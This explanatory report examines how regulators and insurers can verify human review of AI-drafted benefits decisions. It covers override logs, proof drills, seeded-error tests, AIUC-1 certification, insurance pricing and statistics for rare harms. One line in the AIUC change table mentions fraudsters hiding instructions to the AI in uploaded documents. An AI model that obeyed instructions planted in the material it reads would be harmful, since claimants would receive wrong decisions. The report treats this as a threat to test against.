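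An organisation could meet every ICO expectation and still not know how many errors its reviewers catch. The ICO expects override logs, which can't provide a detection rate, but the test that can is optional. Leaving it optional is understandable for a small office, but the ICO should expect the test from an operation that sends 20,000 decisions a month.

### Insurance and employment rules in the United States

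The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the rules depend on the state and the industry. Insurance and employment are good examples because both involve many decisions about individuals.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Guidance that each state can adopt | Expectations for how insurers govern their use of AI |
| Connecticut Bulletin MC-25 | Guidance | An annual certification, and notice of what examiners may request |
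| Connecticut's December 2026 plan | Proposal | Continuing tests of AI, and a way to halt unauthorised actions |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | Law | A definition of human involvement |
| California's 2026 employment limits | Law | New limits on automated employment decisions |

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state insurance regulators, adopted its model bulletin on 4 December 2023. Under the bulletin, how strict an insurer's controls should be depends partly on how much people take part in the final decision. This gives insurers a reason to exaggerate their staff's role, so examiners should check that role before accepting lighter controls.

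Connecticut was the third state to adopt the NAIC's model bulletin, after Alaska and New Hampshire, according to JD Supra. The law firm Day Pitney (2024) notes that Connecticut's version, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024), adds an annual certification that the NAIC's text doesn't require. The bulletin also tells insurers what information and documents the department may request when it investigates how they treat customers, according to the department's announcement (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). This gives insurers notice to keep their review records, but the annual certification is only the insurer's own statement, so it is weak evidence that the review was careful.

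Connecticut now proposes to go further. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that insurers would have to keep testing their AI and have mechanisms to halt unauthorised actions. Continuing tests would be an improvement on an annual certificate, but they would provide little evidence about human review if insurers tested only the software. The final rule should therefore also cover the staff who approve the software's proposals. It would need a broad definition of AI too, because Cigna insisted that PxDx was not AI and could be expected to argue the same about a rule that applied only to AI systems.

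The NAIC is piloting a way for regulators to evaluate insurers' use of AI. It extended the pilot to machine learning in September, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, give people rights over automated technology that businesses use for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. These rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A record that shows only who clicked "approve" would support at most the claim that the person had authority. As with Article 22, a business that can show real review is exempt, so it has a strong incentive to make its review look better than it is.

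California has since added limits on automated employment decisions. Snape (2026) reports in *California's new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* that insurers who cover employers against claims by staff now pay more attention to human oversight and to employers' contracts with software vendors.

### Examining one past case

A regulator with the right to see records still needs a way to check whether they are useful. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes one in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review. In a proof drill, an organisation has a limited time to reconstruct one real decision from its records and produce a file that an independent reader can follow from start to finish. Organisations can run drills on themselves, and regulators can use them in routine examinations or after complaints.

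Suppose a regulator receives a complaint from the family that lost its home after a wrong refusal. It gives the contractor 72 hours, which Bouzoukas considers a useful starting point for some kinds of work. The file needs four parts:

1. What happened: the claim, the AI system's draft, Specialist 07's approval after 41 seconds and the letter, each with its time.
2. The system in force: the model build, instructions and settings on that day, and the approval for the last important change.
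3. What the decision relied on: the exact bank statement the system read, and where it came from.
4. Who was responsible and what followed: the named owner of the review, the checks that took place, the workload that day and any changes made since.

The first part shows the examiner that the specialist never opened the bank statement, and the second that a new version of the instructions had gone live two days earlier. The third shows that the system counted a €600 loan from a relative as wages. The fourth shows that three specialists were ill, so the other five had an average of 1.8 minutes per draft. The contractor has since corrected the instructions, but nobody has rechecked the letters sent in between.

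The examiner should next request every refusal that was sent under the faulty instructions and counted a transfer from a relative as income. Finding a request like this is the best result a drill can have, because the answer may help families who never complained.

The examiner must also make sure that nobody wrote the file during the 72 hours. The mailing house can confirm when it received the letter. If the contractor emails the agency a fingerprint of its records every evening, as suggested earlier, the examiner can check that the approval entry hasn't changed since the day it was made.

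A contractor might instead send its ethics policy, an organisation chart and a well-written account of what probably happened. In Bouzoukas's hypothetical example, a company that sorts customer complaints with AI has an ethics statement and a governance chart but can't connect even one complaint to the system's output and any human review. Bouzoukas says missing the deadline is not proof of wrongdoing, and would have the company fix the gap and retake the test. That is fair in a routine examination, but in a dispute under Article 22, a company that can't explain its decision may lose, as Uber did.

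### What one case can show, and how to choose it

One case can disprove a claim about every letter, and any one of the 60 unreviewed letters was enough to do so. A single case can also show that the contractor broke the law in that instance and that its staff can find records under pressure.

A single drill reveals almost nothing about how often review records are missing. Suppose 3% of letters have no record, as in the contractor's November file. A drill on one random letter would miss the problem 97% of the time. Monthly drills for a year would have a 31% chance of finding at least one such letter, and it would take 99 random letters to raise the chance to 95%. If 30% of letters had no record, twelve drills would almost certainly find one. A few drills can therefore expose widespread failures in record-keeping, but they would probably miss occasional gaps.

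A successful drill is also weak evidence that reviewers catch errors. The contractor perfectly reconstructed the decision on the family's claim, in which the specialist had missed an obvious mistake. The examiner would need a seeded test or a blind second review to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

The examiner should choose the case, just as a buyer should choose its own sample records. The examiner should pick it from the mailing house's list of letters, because the contractor's own file may be missing some.

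With time for only a few drills, it is better to choose some cases at random and some because they look risky. Good candidates for the second group are:

- a refusal that a claimant overturned on appeal;
- an approval from a day when staff were ill;
- a decision made just after the model changed;
- a letter sent during the two-hour logging failure.

The examiner must report the two groups separately, as with referred and random drafts. The random cases should mostly be approvals, because approvals make up most of the work. Approvals are harder for the contractor to document than overrides, which leave behind a changed letter.

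To test whether the contractor keeps its records, an older case is better than the recent ones Bouzoukas suggests. Once the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies, the contractor should still have the logs for a decision made five months ago. If claimants have a year to appeal, the examiner should also check a decision from eleven months ago.

### Do these duties reward paperwork?

Critics can argue that requiring organisations to document oversight mostly produces paperwork. A regulator can read a policy in an afternoon, while watching eight specialists at work takes days, so organisations learn to write good policies. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies often cite an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight, but that a chart "is not an oversight control". Record-keeping can also take time away from the review it is meant to document,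 as it would if the contractor's specialists had to write a reason for every draft.

Uber's case partly supports the critics. The company had protocols telling employees to look beyond the software's findings, and these would probably have satisfied someone working from a checklist. Langer and colleagues raise the same worry about checklists in general.

Without records, nobody can check a past review. The specialist won't remember claim 118204 a year later, and interviewing staff is a poor substitute when a family disputes a particular refusal. Records also exposed the problem at Cigna, which had counted its doctors' denials, and at the drug company, where comparing several months of results revealed the AI tool's error.

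The useful records in those cases were counts, times and results produced in the course of the work rather than to impress a regulator. Policies, charts and annual certificates describe how the work should go, and an organisation can produce them without changing anything. Regulators should therefore ask for few documents of that kind and many records from the work itself, most of which software can create without taking up a specialist's time. The IAPP's list of better evidence partly meets this standard. It includes a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalation and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

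Regulators who use even good records carelessly can discourage companies from keeping honest ones. A contractor that records every 41-second approval gives an examiner evidence to criticise, while a competitor that records nothing can claim that its specialists are thorough. If the regulator fines the first and sends the second a letter about improving its record-keeping, other companies will conclude that it is safer not to keep records. The Amsterdam court avoided this by requiring Uber to show that its employees had really intervened. Regulators could likewise treat a review as not having happened unless the organisation can demonstrate it.

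## How an insurer could use the record to accept and price a risk

An insurer has to estimate what the contractor's mistakes will cost over the coming year, whereas a regulator looks back at whether the contractor followed the law.

Suppose the contractor applies for errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, under which the insurer pays if someone successfully sues the contractor over mistakes in its work. A wrong refusal of benefits rarely leads to a claim on the policy, because most people who receive one appeal or give up rather than sue.

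| What the insurer needs to know | In the benefits example | What the review records can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: how much could go wrong | 240,000 letters a year, and the money that depends on each | The number and type of decisions |
| Claim frequency | The expected number of insurance claims a year | Overrides, which give an estimate of escaped errors if someone has tested the reviewers |
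| Claim size | Compensation and lawyers' fees | The amount and type of each known error |
| Accumulation: the chance of many claims at once | How many of the insurer's customers depend on the same model | The model and configuration behind each letter |

An insurer estimates the expected yearly cost of claims by multiplying their frequency by their average size. At 0.1 claims a year and €200,000 per claim, the expected cost is €20,000 a year. The premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit, and a margin for bad years.

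Many insurers collect little of this information. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, reports that technology companies can buy standard errors and omissions (E&O) cover with an added AI clause (an endorsement) at a price based on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. An insurer that looked only at headcount would not see that the same eight specialists had taken on 30,000 letters a month.

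In its reply to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggests more relevant measures for AI agents, including the highest value of transactions a system can initiate, how fast it can initiate them, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. The time needed to detect and reverse a mistake matters a great deal for benefits, because the agency can correct an underpayment within a week at little cost but may not be able to undo an eviction.

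### The market in late 2026

The contractor may already have lost cover without noticing. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and E&O policies. In the UK, some insurers are instead adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Other policies don't mention AI at all, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think tank's warning that this could lead to disputed claims.

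Insurers are excluding a risk they can't yet measure rather than responding to heavy losses. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date". Doyle also warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

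A few firms sell dedicated cover. Proeve describes four of them, three of which are Lloyd's coverholders, meaning that insurers in the Lloyd's of London market authorise them to issue policies:

| Firm | What it offers | Main basis for judging the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | aiSure, which pays if a model falls below an agreed accuracy or produces discriminatory outputs | The model's measured performance |
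| Armilla | Standalone AI liability cover | Its own evaluations, of which it has done more than 500 |
| AIUC | Certification of an AI system, followed by insurance through the insurer Beazley | Thousands of simulated attacks, and an audit against AIUC-1 |
| Testudo | AI liability cover | Data on AI lawsuits, which are still few |

Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018. Its subsidiary HSB has added a general liability product for AI, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026).

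If a policy pays when a model's accuracy drops, the insurer mainly needs to know the error rate of the model's drafts, because a specialist who corrects a wrong draft doesn't make the model more accurate. A liability policy covers harm to other people, so the insurer also needs to know how many errors get past the specialists.

### What underwriters ask about review

Underwriters want strong audit trails and a person who can override the model, according to Risk & Insurance. Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty calls human-in-the-loop procedures a "massive benefit and risk mitigator", especially in areas like medical triage and lending. He may be right, but the article gives no figures for how much these procedures reduce claims.

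Insurers don't agree on how to assess AI, let alone what to ask about human review. Proeve finds that insurers offering AI cover have little in common in their approaches, and Rosanes reports a split market with no clear standard. The Royal Gazette quotes a Gallagher Re executive, Scarratt, who asked whether underwriters should study lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". The rules on insurers' own use of AI don't settle what insurers should ask customers.

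An insurer that prices by headcount and one that tests the model probably ask different questions about reviewers, though none of the evidence above directly compares application forms. One insurer could therefore give the contractor a discount for having eight specialists, while another asks how many errors those specialists catch.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is the most detailed public example of a standard with insurance attached. Accredited outside auditors check a system's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests and issues the certificate. In August, Lovable became the first coding-agent platform to get the certificate (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). In October, AIUC and the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, announced a joint assurance certification, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell,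 2026).

Certification may not assure a buyer or insurer that a system has effective human review, because most of the relevant items are voluntary in the release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its reply. Whole requirements can be optional. Within a requirement, a company "should" implement core controls and "may" implement supplemental ones.

| Item | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C007 | Flagging high-risk outputs for human review | Optional requirement |
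| C007.3 | A procedure for people to review the flagged outputs | Supplemental |
| C005.2 | Escalating high-risk content to a person | Supplemental |
| C009 | Letting users pause, stop or redirect the system | Optional requirement |
| D003.4 | Human approval before sensitive tool operations | Supplemental |
| E015 | Basic logs of inputs, processing steps and outputs | Core |
| E015 | Logs of human approvals, and logs that expose tampering | Supplemental |

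Even a company that chooses C007 can meet its core controls by defining high-risk outputs and detecting them automatically, because the procedure for a person to review them is supplemental. The Cloud Security Alliance includes human reviews of flagged outputs in its summary of what AIUC-1 assesses, so a reader could easily assume that every certified system has them.

The evidence for the review procedure can also be thin. A copy of an earlier version, myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, lists workflow documents and the settings of a ticketing system as typical evidence. An auditor could confirm from these that the contractor has a queue and assigns reviewers to it, but not that the reviewers catch errors. AIUC-1 requires outside tests of the AI system for harmful outputs, invented facts and unauthorised tool use at least every three months, but it has no equivalent test for the people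 who review the system's work.

A standard for AI agents can reasonably leave human review optional, since some agents do low-risk work that nobody needs to approve. But the insurer should then ask which optional items the applicant selected and which release of the standard it was certified under. AIUC has already merged or retired some requirements, so certificates from different dates may not cover the same controls.

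AIUC itself distinguishes certification from assurance about a particular deployment, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". Proeve also raises the concern that an evaluation isn't independent if the evaluator sells the insurance. But a certifier that loses money on bad certificates has a reason to be strict. The strength of that reason depends on how AIUC and Beazley share the losses, so a customer should ask about this.

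### Gallagher Re's criticism

In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a report on the difficulty of insuring AI models that outsiders can't freely test. The report began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to a vetted group. More broadly, in a passage that Proeve quotes, Gallagher Re criticised current AI evaluations because they "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

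The usual evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that measures accuracy under controlled conditions. Losses happen when a model is in use, where inputs are messier and the supplier may update the model. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re told Global Reinsurance that insurers could end up charging for uncertainty instead of actual risk, which would raise costs for everyone. Gallagher Re wants models tested on real-world inputs, under attack, and over time as they change. The tests should measure how consistent a model's decisions are, how it fails, and whether many deployments could fail together.

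Benchmarks may make simultaneous failures more likely. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Insurance Business), Pocock argues that companies competing for high scores on a narrow test can make their models more alike.

The criticism applies much less to a seeded-error test of the contractor's specialists than to a model's benchmark score, because the test uses real cases and can be rerun after each update. But the test still measures errors rather than the claims an insurer pays. Its detection rate would supply only a measurable signal, and Proeve says underwriters need a validated chain from such a signal to loss frequency, then severity, then a whole portfolio of policies. He has seen no public demonstration of one.

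### Why a year without claims means little

The simplest evidence an applicant can offer is a clean claims history. Insurers combine this history with what they already believe about similar businesses, and a standard formula shows how much one year of claims history should change their estimate of the risk.

Suppose the insurer initially expects 0.1 claims a year from a firm like the contractor, which is one claim every ten years. It is unsure of this figure, so it represents its belief with a gamma distribution (a curve over possible claim rates) of shape 2 and rate 20 policy-years. This is roughly as informative as having seen 2 claims in 20 years of similar policies. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, the updated estimate is:

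(2 + number of new claims) ÷ (20 + number of new policy-years)

Before any new evidence, the expected number of claims per year is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.100. After one year without a claim, it is 2 ÷ 21, or about 0.095. At €200,000 per claim, the expected annual cost falls from €20,000 to about €19,050. The contractor would need 20 claim-free years to halve the estimate, and by then it would have replaced the model many times.

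The estimate changes so little because even a contractor with a high claim rate is likely to go a year without a claim. If the true rate were 0.4 claims a year, four times the insurer's estimate, the contractor would still have a 67% chance of no claims that year. At a true rate of 0.1, the chance would be 90%.

The 240,000 review records the contractor produces in that year don't change this calculation, because the formula uses only the numbers of policy-years and claims. To use the records, the insurer needs to know how reviewers' errors relate to claims.

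### Turning escaped errors into expected claims

With 400 wrong drafts a month, up to 4,800 errors a year could escape. If reviewers catch 75% of them, as they did in the seeded test, 1,200 errors a year will escape.

Assume that one escaped error in 12,000 leads to an insurance claim. Without effective review, expected claims are 4,800 ÷ 12,000, or 0.4 a year. With effective review, they are 1,200 ÷ 12,000, or 0.1 a year. At €200,000 per claim, effective review reduces the expected annual cost from €80,000 to €20,000. The seeded test could therefore justify a much larger change in price than a year without claims could.

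The figure of one in 12,000 is an assumption, with no data behind it. Other values give very different results:

| Escaped errors per claim | Expected claims with 4,800 escapes | Expected claims with 1,200 escapes | Yearly saving at €200,000 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.6 | 0.4 | €240,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | €60,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 | €12,000 |

In each row, catching 75% of errors cuts expected claims by 75%. An insurer that doesn't know the conversion rate could therefore use a seeded test to rank two otherwise similar applicants, but couldn't calculate the right premium for either.

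Even the 75% reduction assumes that the specialists catch costly errors as often as harmless ones. Suppose all the lawsuits come from errors hidden in documents that the draft doesn't mention. The specialists caught only 30% of those in the seeded test, so expected claims would fall from 0.4 to 0.28, not to 0.1. The insurer should ask for detection rates by severity and give most weight to the rates for errors that someone might sue over.

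False alarms also add errors. At Specialist A's rate of 392 wrong changes a month, the team would create 4,704 new errors a year. Adding the errors that escaped review brings the total to 5,904. If both kinds led to claims at the same rate, the insurer should expect 0.49 claims a year, more than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. A wrongly granted benefit may be less likely to cause a lawsuit than a wrong refusal, but the insurer should still ask for the false-alarm rate.

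### What data would supply the conversion rate

To estimate how many escaped errors lead to one claim, an insurer needs the number of escaped errors and the number of claims they caused, both from the same group of deployers. It can estimate the number of escaped errors from seeded tests or blind second reviews, but the claims may take years to arrive. Each claim must also include the case identifier so that the insurer can match it to a review record.

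The contractor alone could not provide enough data, because at 1,200 escaped errors a year and the assumed claim rate, it would take about 100 years to produce ten claims. A hundred similar contractors together could produce them in one year. Ten claims from 120,000 escaped errors would still give only a rough estimate, though one far better than a guess, with a 95% interval from about one claim per 6,500 escaped errors to one per 25,000.

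Insurers would therefore have to pool their data or use a public source. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the US think tank CSIS, proposes an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the aviation safety reporting system. CSIS calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the others depend on it, because it would supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are.

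An insurer could not calculate the conversion rate from a database of incidents alone, because the database would omit escaped errors that caused too little harm to be reported. AIUC proposes that financial institutions use a common classification for incidents and near misses, including the control that prevented or limited each loss. The contractor's correct overrides are near misses, so its review records could supply many examples.

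### Many claims at once

Insurance works best when one customer's losses are unrelated to another's. Suppose an insurer covers 50 firms like the contractor and expects 0.1 claims a year from each, or 5 in total. If the claims are independent, a year with 15 or more should occur about once in 4,400 years.

But suppose all 50 firms use the same model, and each year there is a 10% chance of a faulty update that causes a claim at every firm. The average is still 5 claims a year, but there are none in nine years out of ten and 50 in the other. An insurer that based its premiums on the average and kept only enough money for 15 claims would be unable to pay all 50.

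An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business, and Munich Re cited it as evidence of the risk of relying on shared providers. People notice a loss of service like this one, but wrong benefit letters could go out for weeks before anyone realized they were connected.

If review records include the exact model build, the insurer could find out how many of its customers used the build of 14 September and limit how many more customers using it to accept. The Royal Gazette reports that Gallagher Re recommends that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, treat AI as a market-wide risk and limit their total exposure.

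Human review reduces accumulation only if reviewers catch the shared fault. If the update makes every system ignore covering letters, and reviewers at all 50 firms also leave those letters unopened, review adds almost no protection. The damage then depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. The contractor sends about 4,700 letters a week, so finding the fault in one day instead of seven would spare roughly 4,000 people.

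### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have already tried to price a risk by asking applicants about their safeguards. One of the main questions was whether they used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Proeve, who was chief operating officer of a cyber insurance firm, recalls that applicants answered "yes" but that "half the time they didn't have it deployed properly", though this is not a measured rate. He says insurers began to verify the answers independently only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

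An insurer may try to cancel a policy over an application answer it believes was wrong, as in *Travelers v. International Control Services*. The insured manufacturer had stated in its application that it used MFA, and then suffered a ransomware attack. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy from the start, alleging that MFA protected the company's firewall but not its servers. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so the court never decided whether the answer was false or how much it mattered.

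"Does a person review every AI decision?" is the same kind of question. The contractor might honestly answer "yes" because its procedures require it, even though 60 letters went out unreviewed in November and another 320 have no surviving record. The contractor would be safer giving the insurer those numbers, along with the date and result of the last seeded test. It should also correct its answer if it changes the process before the policy begins.

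Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, if a business carelessly misdescribes its risk and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, the insurer can reduce its claim payments to the share of the correct premium that the business paid. A contractor that paid €30,000 when the correct premium was €40,000 would receive 75% of a valid claim. If the business misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium.

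Cyber insurance also shows how hard it is to estimate how much a safeguard reduces losses, even in a much older market. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., 2023) found that multifactor authentication (MFA) reduced the risk of a Microsoft business account being compromised by more than 99%. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (Marsh McLennan, 2023) compared companies' answers about their security with their insurance claims. Companies that used MFA broadly were only 1.4 times less likely to have a cyber incident, while those that systematically secured their computers' settings were nearly six times less likely.

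The two studies measured different things, and Marsh McLennan relied on companies' own answers, so the gap between their results isn't an exact discount. But a safeguard can block one route almost perfectly while claims continue from others, because attackers who can't steal a password can use an unpatched server. Similarly, specialists could catch 99% of wrong income figures while the contractor is sued over data leaks. The Marsh McLennan study is still a good model for AI insurers because it connected safeguards to claims across many companies.

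The comparison with cyber insurance has limits. Security-rating firms can scan a company's internet connections from outside, but Proeve points out that an outsider can't see an AI agent's authority, its approval thresholds or what happens after a wrong decision. Insurers may also need to ask about safeguards other than cyber controls. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence to underwriters, so she has an interest in that conclusion, but there is no obvious reason a firewall would stop a wrong benefit letter.

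### How a record can support or defeat a claim

Suppose a group of families sues the contractor over wrongful refusals, and the contractor asks its insurer to pay. Each part of the audit trail could help either side:

| Evidence | How it could help the contractor | How it could help the insurer refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The AI draft and model build | It dates the error to the policy period | It proves that AI wrote the letter, which may bring an exclusion into play |
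| The documents opened and the written reason | They are evidence of reasonable care, and may defeat the lawsuit itself | The specialist opened nothing |
| The match with the mailing house's list | A specialist approved the letters before dispatch | The contractor broke a promise to review every letter |
| Earlier overrides for the same fault | The contractor found the fault and acted on it | The contractor knew of the fault before it bought the policy |

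Human review makes AI exclusions harder to apply. If the system drafted a wrong refusal and a specialist approved it, the contractor could argue that the loss came from ordinary human carelessness, which its E&O policy covers. The insurer would reply that there would have been no wrong letter without the AI system. Nick Studer of Marsh Risk warns in Saini's report that AI will be "impossible to unbundle" from the causes of some losses. The contractor should therefore get the insurer to state in writing, before the policy starts, whether the policy covers an AI error that a person approved.

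The contractor should be just as careful about promising that a specialist will review every letter. If cover depends on that promise, one logging failure could give the insurer grounds to dispute a claim. A better term would require the contractor to report lapses promptly and recheck the affected letters, and would keep cover in place in the meantime.

### Why neither side may want to look

According to Proeve, policyholders resist giving insurers their internal data because they fear the insurer will use it against them in a dispute over cover. The table above suggests this fear is reasonable. Shared records could also end up with people who are suing the policyholder.

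Insurers have their own reasons not to inspect a customer's systems or records. Proeve learned at the cyber firm that an insurer could face a negligence claim if it scanned a customer's network, found a weakness and did nothing. He thinks the problem is worse with AI, because weaknesses are harder to define and there is no patch to install. An insurer that has seen the 60 unreviewed letters before issuing the policy would also struggle to argue later that the contractor had misled it.

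So the insurer asks a yes-or-no question, the contractor says "yes", and both avoid an awkward conversation until there is a claim. This suits them only while claims are rare. The contractor buys cover that may not pay out, and a careful firm pays the same premium as a careless one.

Proeve proposes an independent body between the contractor and the insurer, similar to a credit-rating agency. It could run the seeded test for the contractor, check the coverage of the records and give the insurer only a few results: the number of letters, the share with a matching review, detection and false-alarm rates by severity, and the model build. The records would stay with the contractor unless there was a claim.

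If the contractor chose and paid the tester, it could look for a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies are usually paid by the borrowers they rate, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The insurer should therefore choose the tester, or a group of insurers could pay for the testing jointly. The policy should also bar the insurer from refusing a claim because of a poor test result that the contractor honestly disclosed, since otherwise the contractor would be safer not taking the test.

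## What the record leaves unproved and what other evidence is needed

Even if the contractor's records are accurate and complete, and an independent tester confirms that its specialists catch most errors, the service could still be unsafe. A disaster may not have happened yet, the system or its users may change, experts may not recognise some errors, or the system may produce work faster than anyone can read it. More review records of the same kind would do little to address any of these problems.

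### A disaster that has not happened yet

Suppose 20,000 letters go out in a month and none of them causes severe harm, such as an eviction or a death. Let p be the chance that any one letter causes such harm. If the letters are independent of one another, the chance of a whole month without severe harm is (1 − p)^20,000. The highest plausible value of p is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^20,000 = 0.05

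Taking logarithms of both sides gives 20,000 × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3 ÷ 20,000. At any higher rate, a clean month would have had less than a 5% chance. A clean month is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 3 severe cases in every 20,000 letters, or 36 a year.

The same steps give an upper limit of 3 ÷ n for any number of cases n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded doctors of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

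| Letters without severe harm | Time at 20,000 a month | Upper limit on the rate | Severe cases a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 month | 1 in 6,667 | 36 |
| 240,000 | 1 year | 1 in 80,000 | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 12.5 years | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24 |

To show that fewer than one letter in a million causes severe harm, the contractor would need 12.5 years with no such harm and no change in its software, staff or claimants.

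The true rate may be far below the upper limit of 36 severe cases a year, so the limit is not a forecast. But a month without severe cases is weak evidence of a much lower rate, because a service that causes one a month on average would still have a 37% chance of a month with none. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions against mixing upper limits with other kinds of estimate, as an agency would if it compared one supplier's upper limit with another's average.

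Clean results are much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts for testing whether AI models produce harmful output. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of such prompts would have a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, while one that responds harmfully to 0.1% would have a 59% chance.

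The contractor's clean month could be even weaker evidence for two reasons. First, some severe cases may go unnoticed. If only half are found, the limit doubles to 72 a year. Second, letters can go wrong together because they share a model and its instructions. Kaur shows that if items come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, every 1.9 items carry about as much information as one independent item. The 20,000 letters would then count as roughly 10,500, and the limit would rise to nearly 6 severe cases a month.

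The agency can learn more by limiting what the software may do and then testing that limit. Suppose it bars the software from drafting refusals for claimants in obvious danger, such as people who are terminally ill or about to lose their home. The software must pass those claims to a specialist, who decides them from the file. Twenty such claims a month, at half an hour each, would take ten hours of specialist time.

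The software still has to recognise these claims. Testers could write 300 of them, and if the software refers all 300 to specialists, the rule puts its miss rate at no more than 1%. With 20 such claims a month, it would treat at most 2.4 a year as routine. This limit is far lower than the 36 obtained from 20,000 cases because the testers concentrated on dangerous claims. The limit holds only if real claimants describe their situations much as the testers did, and it doesn't cover dangers nobody thought of. Specialists can also decide the referred claims wrongly.

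### When the service changes

Few AI services stay the same for a year, let alone 12.5 years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a claim about reliability only if the tests used the same version of the software. By that standard, the contractor's evidence starts to lose value with the next update.

An update can affect a product's quality even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons and introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It also added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

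The bug, which made a programming tool forgetful, had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests. Anthropic started investigating because users complained, and then took more than a week to find the cause. Complaints are therefore an essential part of monitoring, but they would work less well for benefits decisions because a claimant, unlike a programmer who notices the tool getting worse, sees one letter and has nothing to compare it with.

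AIUC suggests a list of changes that should lead an organisation to reassess its AI system. It wrote the list for financial institutions and says it is not exhaustive, but every item has an equivalent in the benefits service:

| Change on AIUC's list | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | A new build of the drafting model | Error rate and seeded test |
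| Instructions, policies, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails | A new line about loans from relatives | Drafts that involve loans |
| Data sources, rights or sensitivity, or the mix of real data | Claimants start to photograph their bank statements | Whether the software reads the figures correctly |
| Tools, connected systems, code execution or external communications | The software can email claimants | What it can send without approval |
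| Identities, credentials, permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds | Small awards no longer need a specialist | Errors in small awards |
| Memory, stored state, autonomy, planning horizon, delegation or interaction between agents | The software remembers earlier claims | Whether one person's facts appear in another's letter |
| Monitoring, logging, incident handling, recovery or human oversight | The team shrinks from eight to five | Capacity check and seeded test |
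| Hosting, deployment environment, supply chain or a critical third party | A move to another cloud company | Logs and recovery from an outage |
| Scale, geography, customers, business line, critical status or intended use | The agency adds disability benefits | Nearly everything |
| Threats, a serious incident or near miss, worse performance or a newly found capability | Fraudsters hide instructions to the AI in uploaded documents | Resistance to such attacks |

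AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment after a change if the organisation can show which parts of the system the change does not affect. If a change takes the system outside its approved limits, as adding disability benefits would, AIUC would have the organisation revisit the decision to deploy the system before expanding its use.

Reassessment is cheaper if the agency prepares for it. The agency could keep a set of 2,000 past claims for which experts have confirmed the correct outcome, and run each new version of the software on them before release. This would catch many faults before any claimant received a letter. The agency would have to update the set whenever the benefit rules changed.

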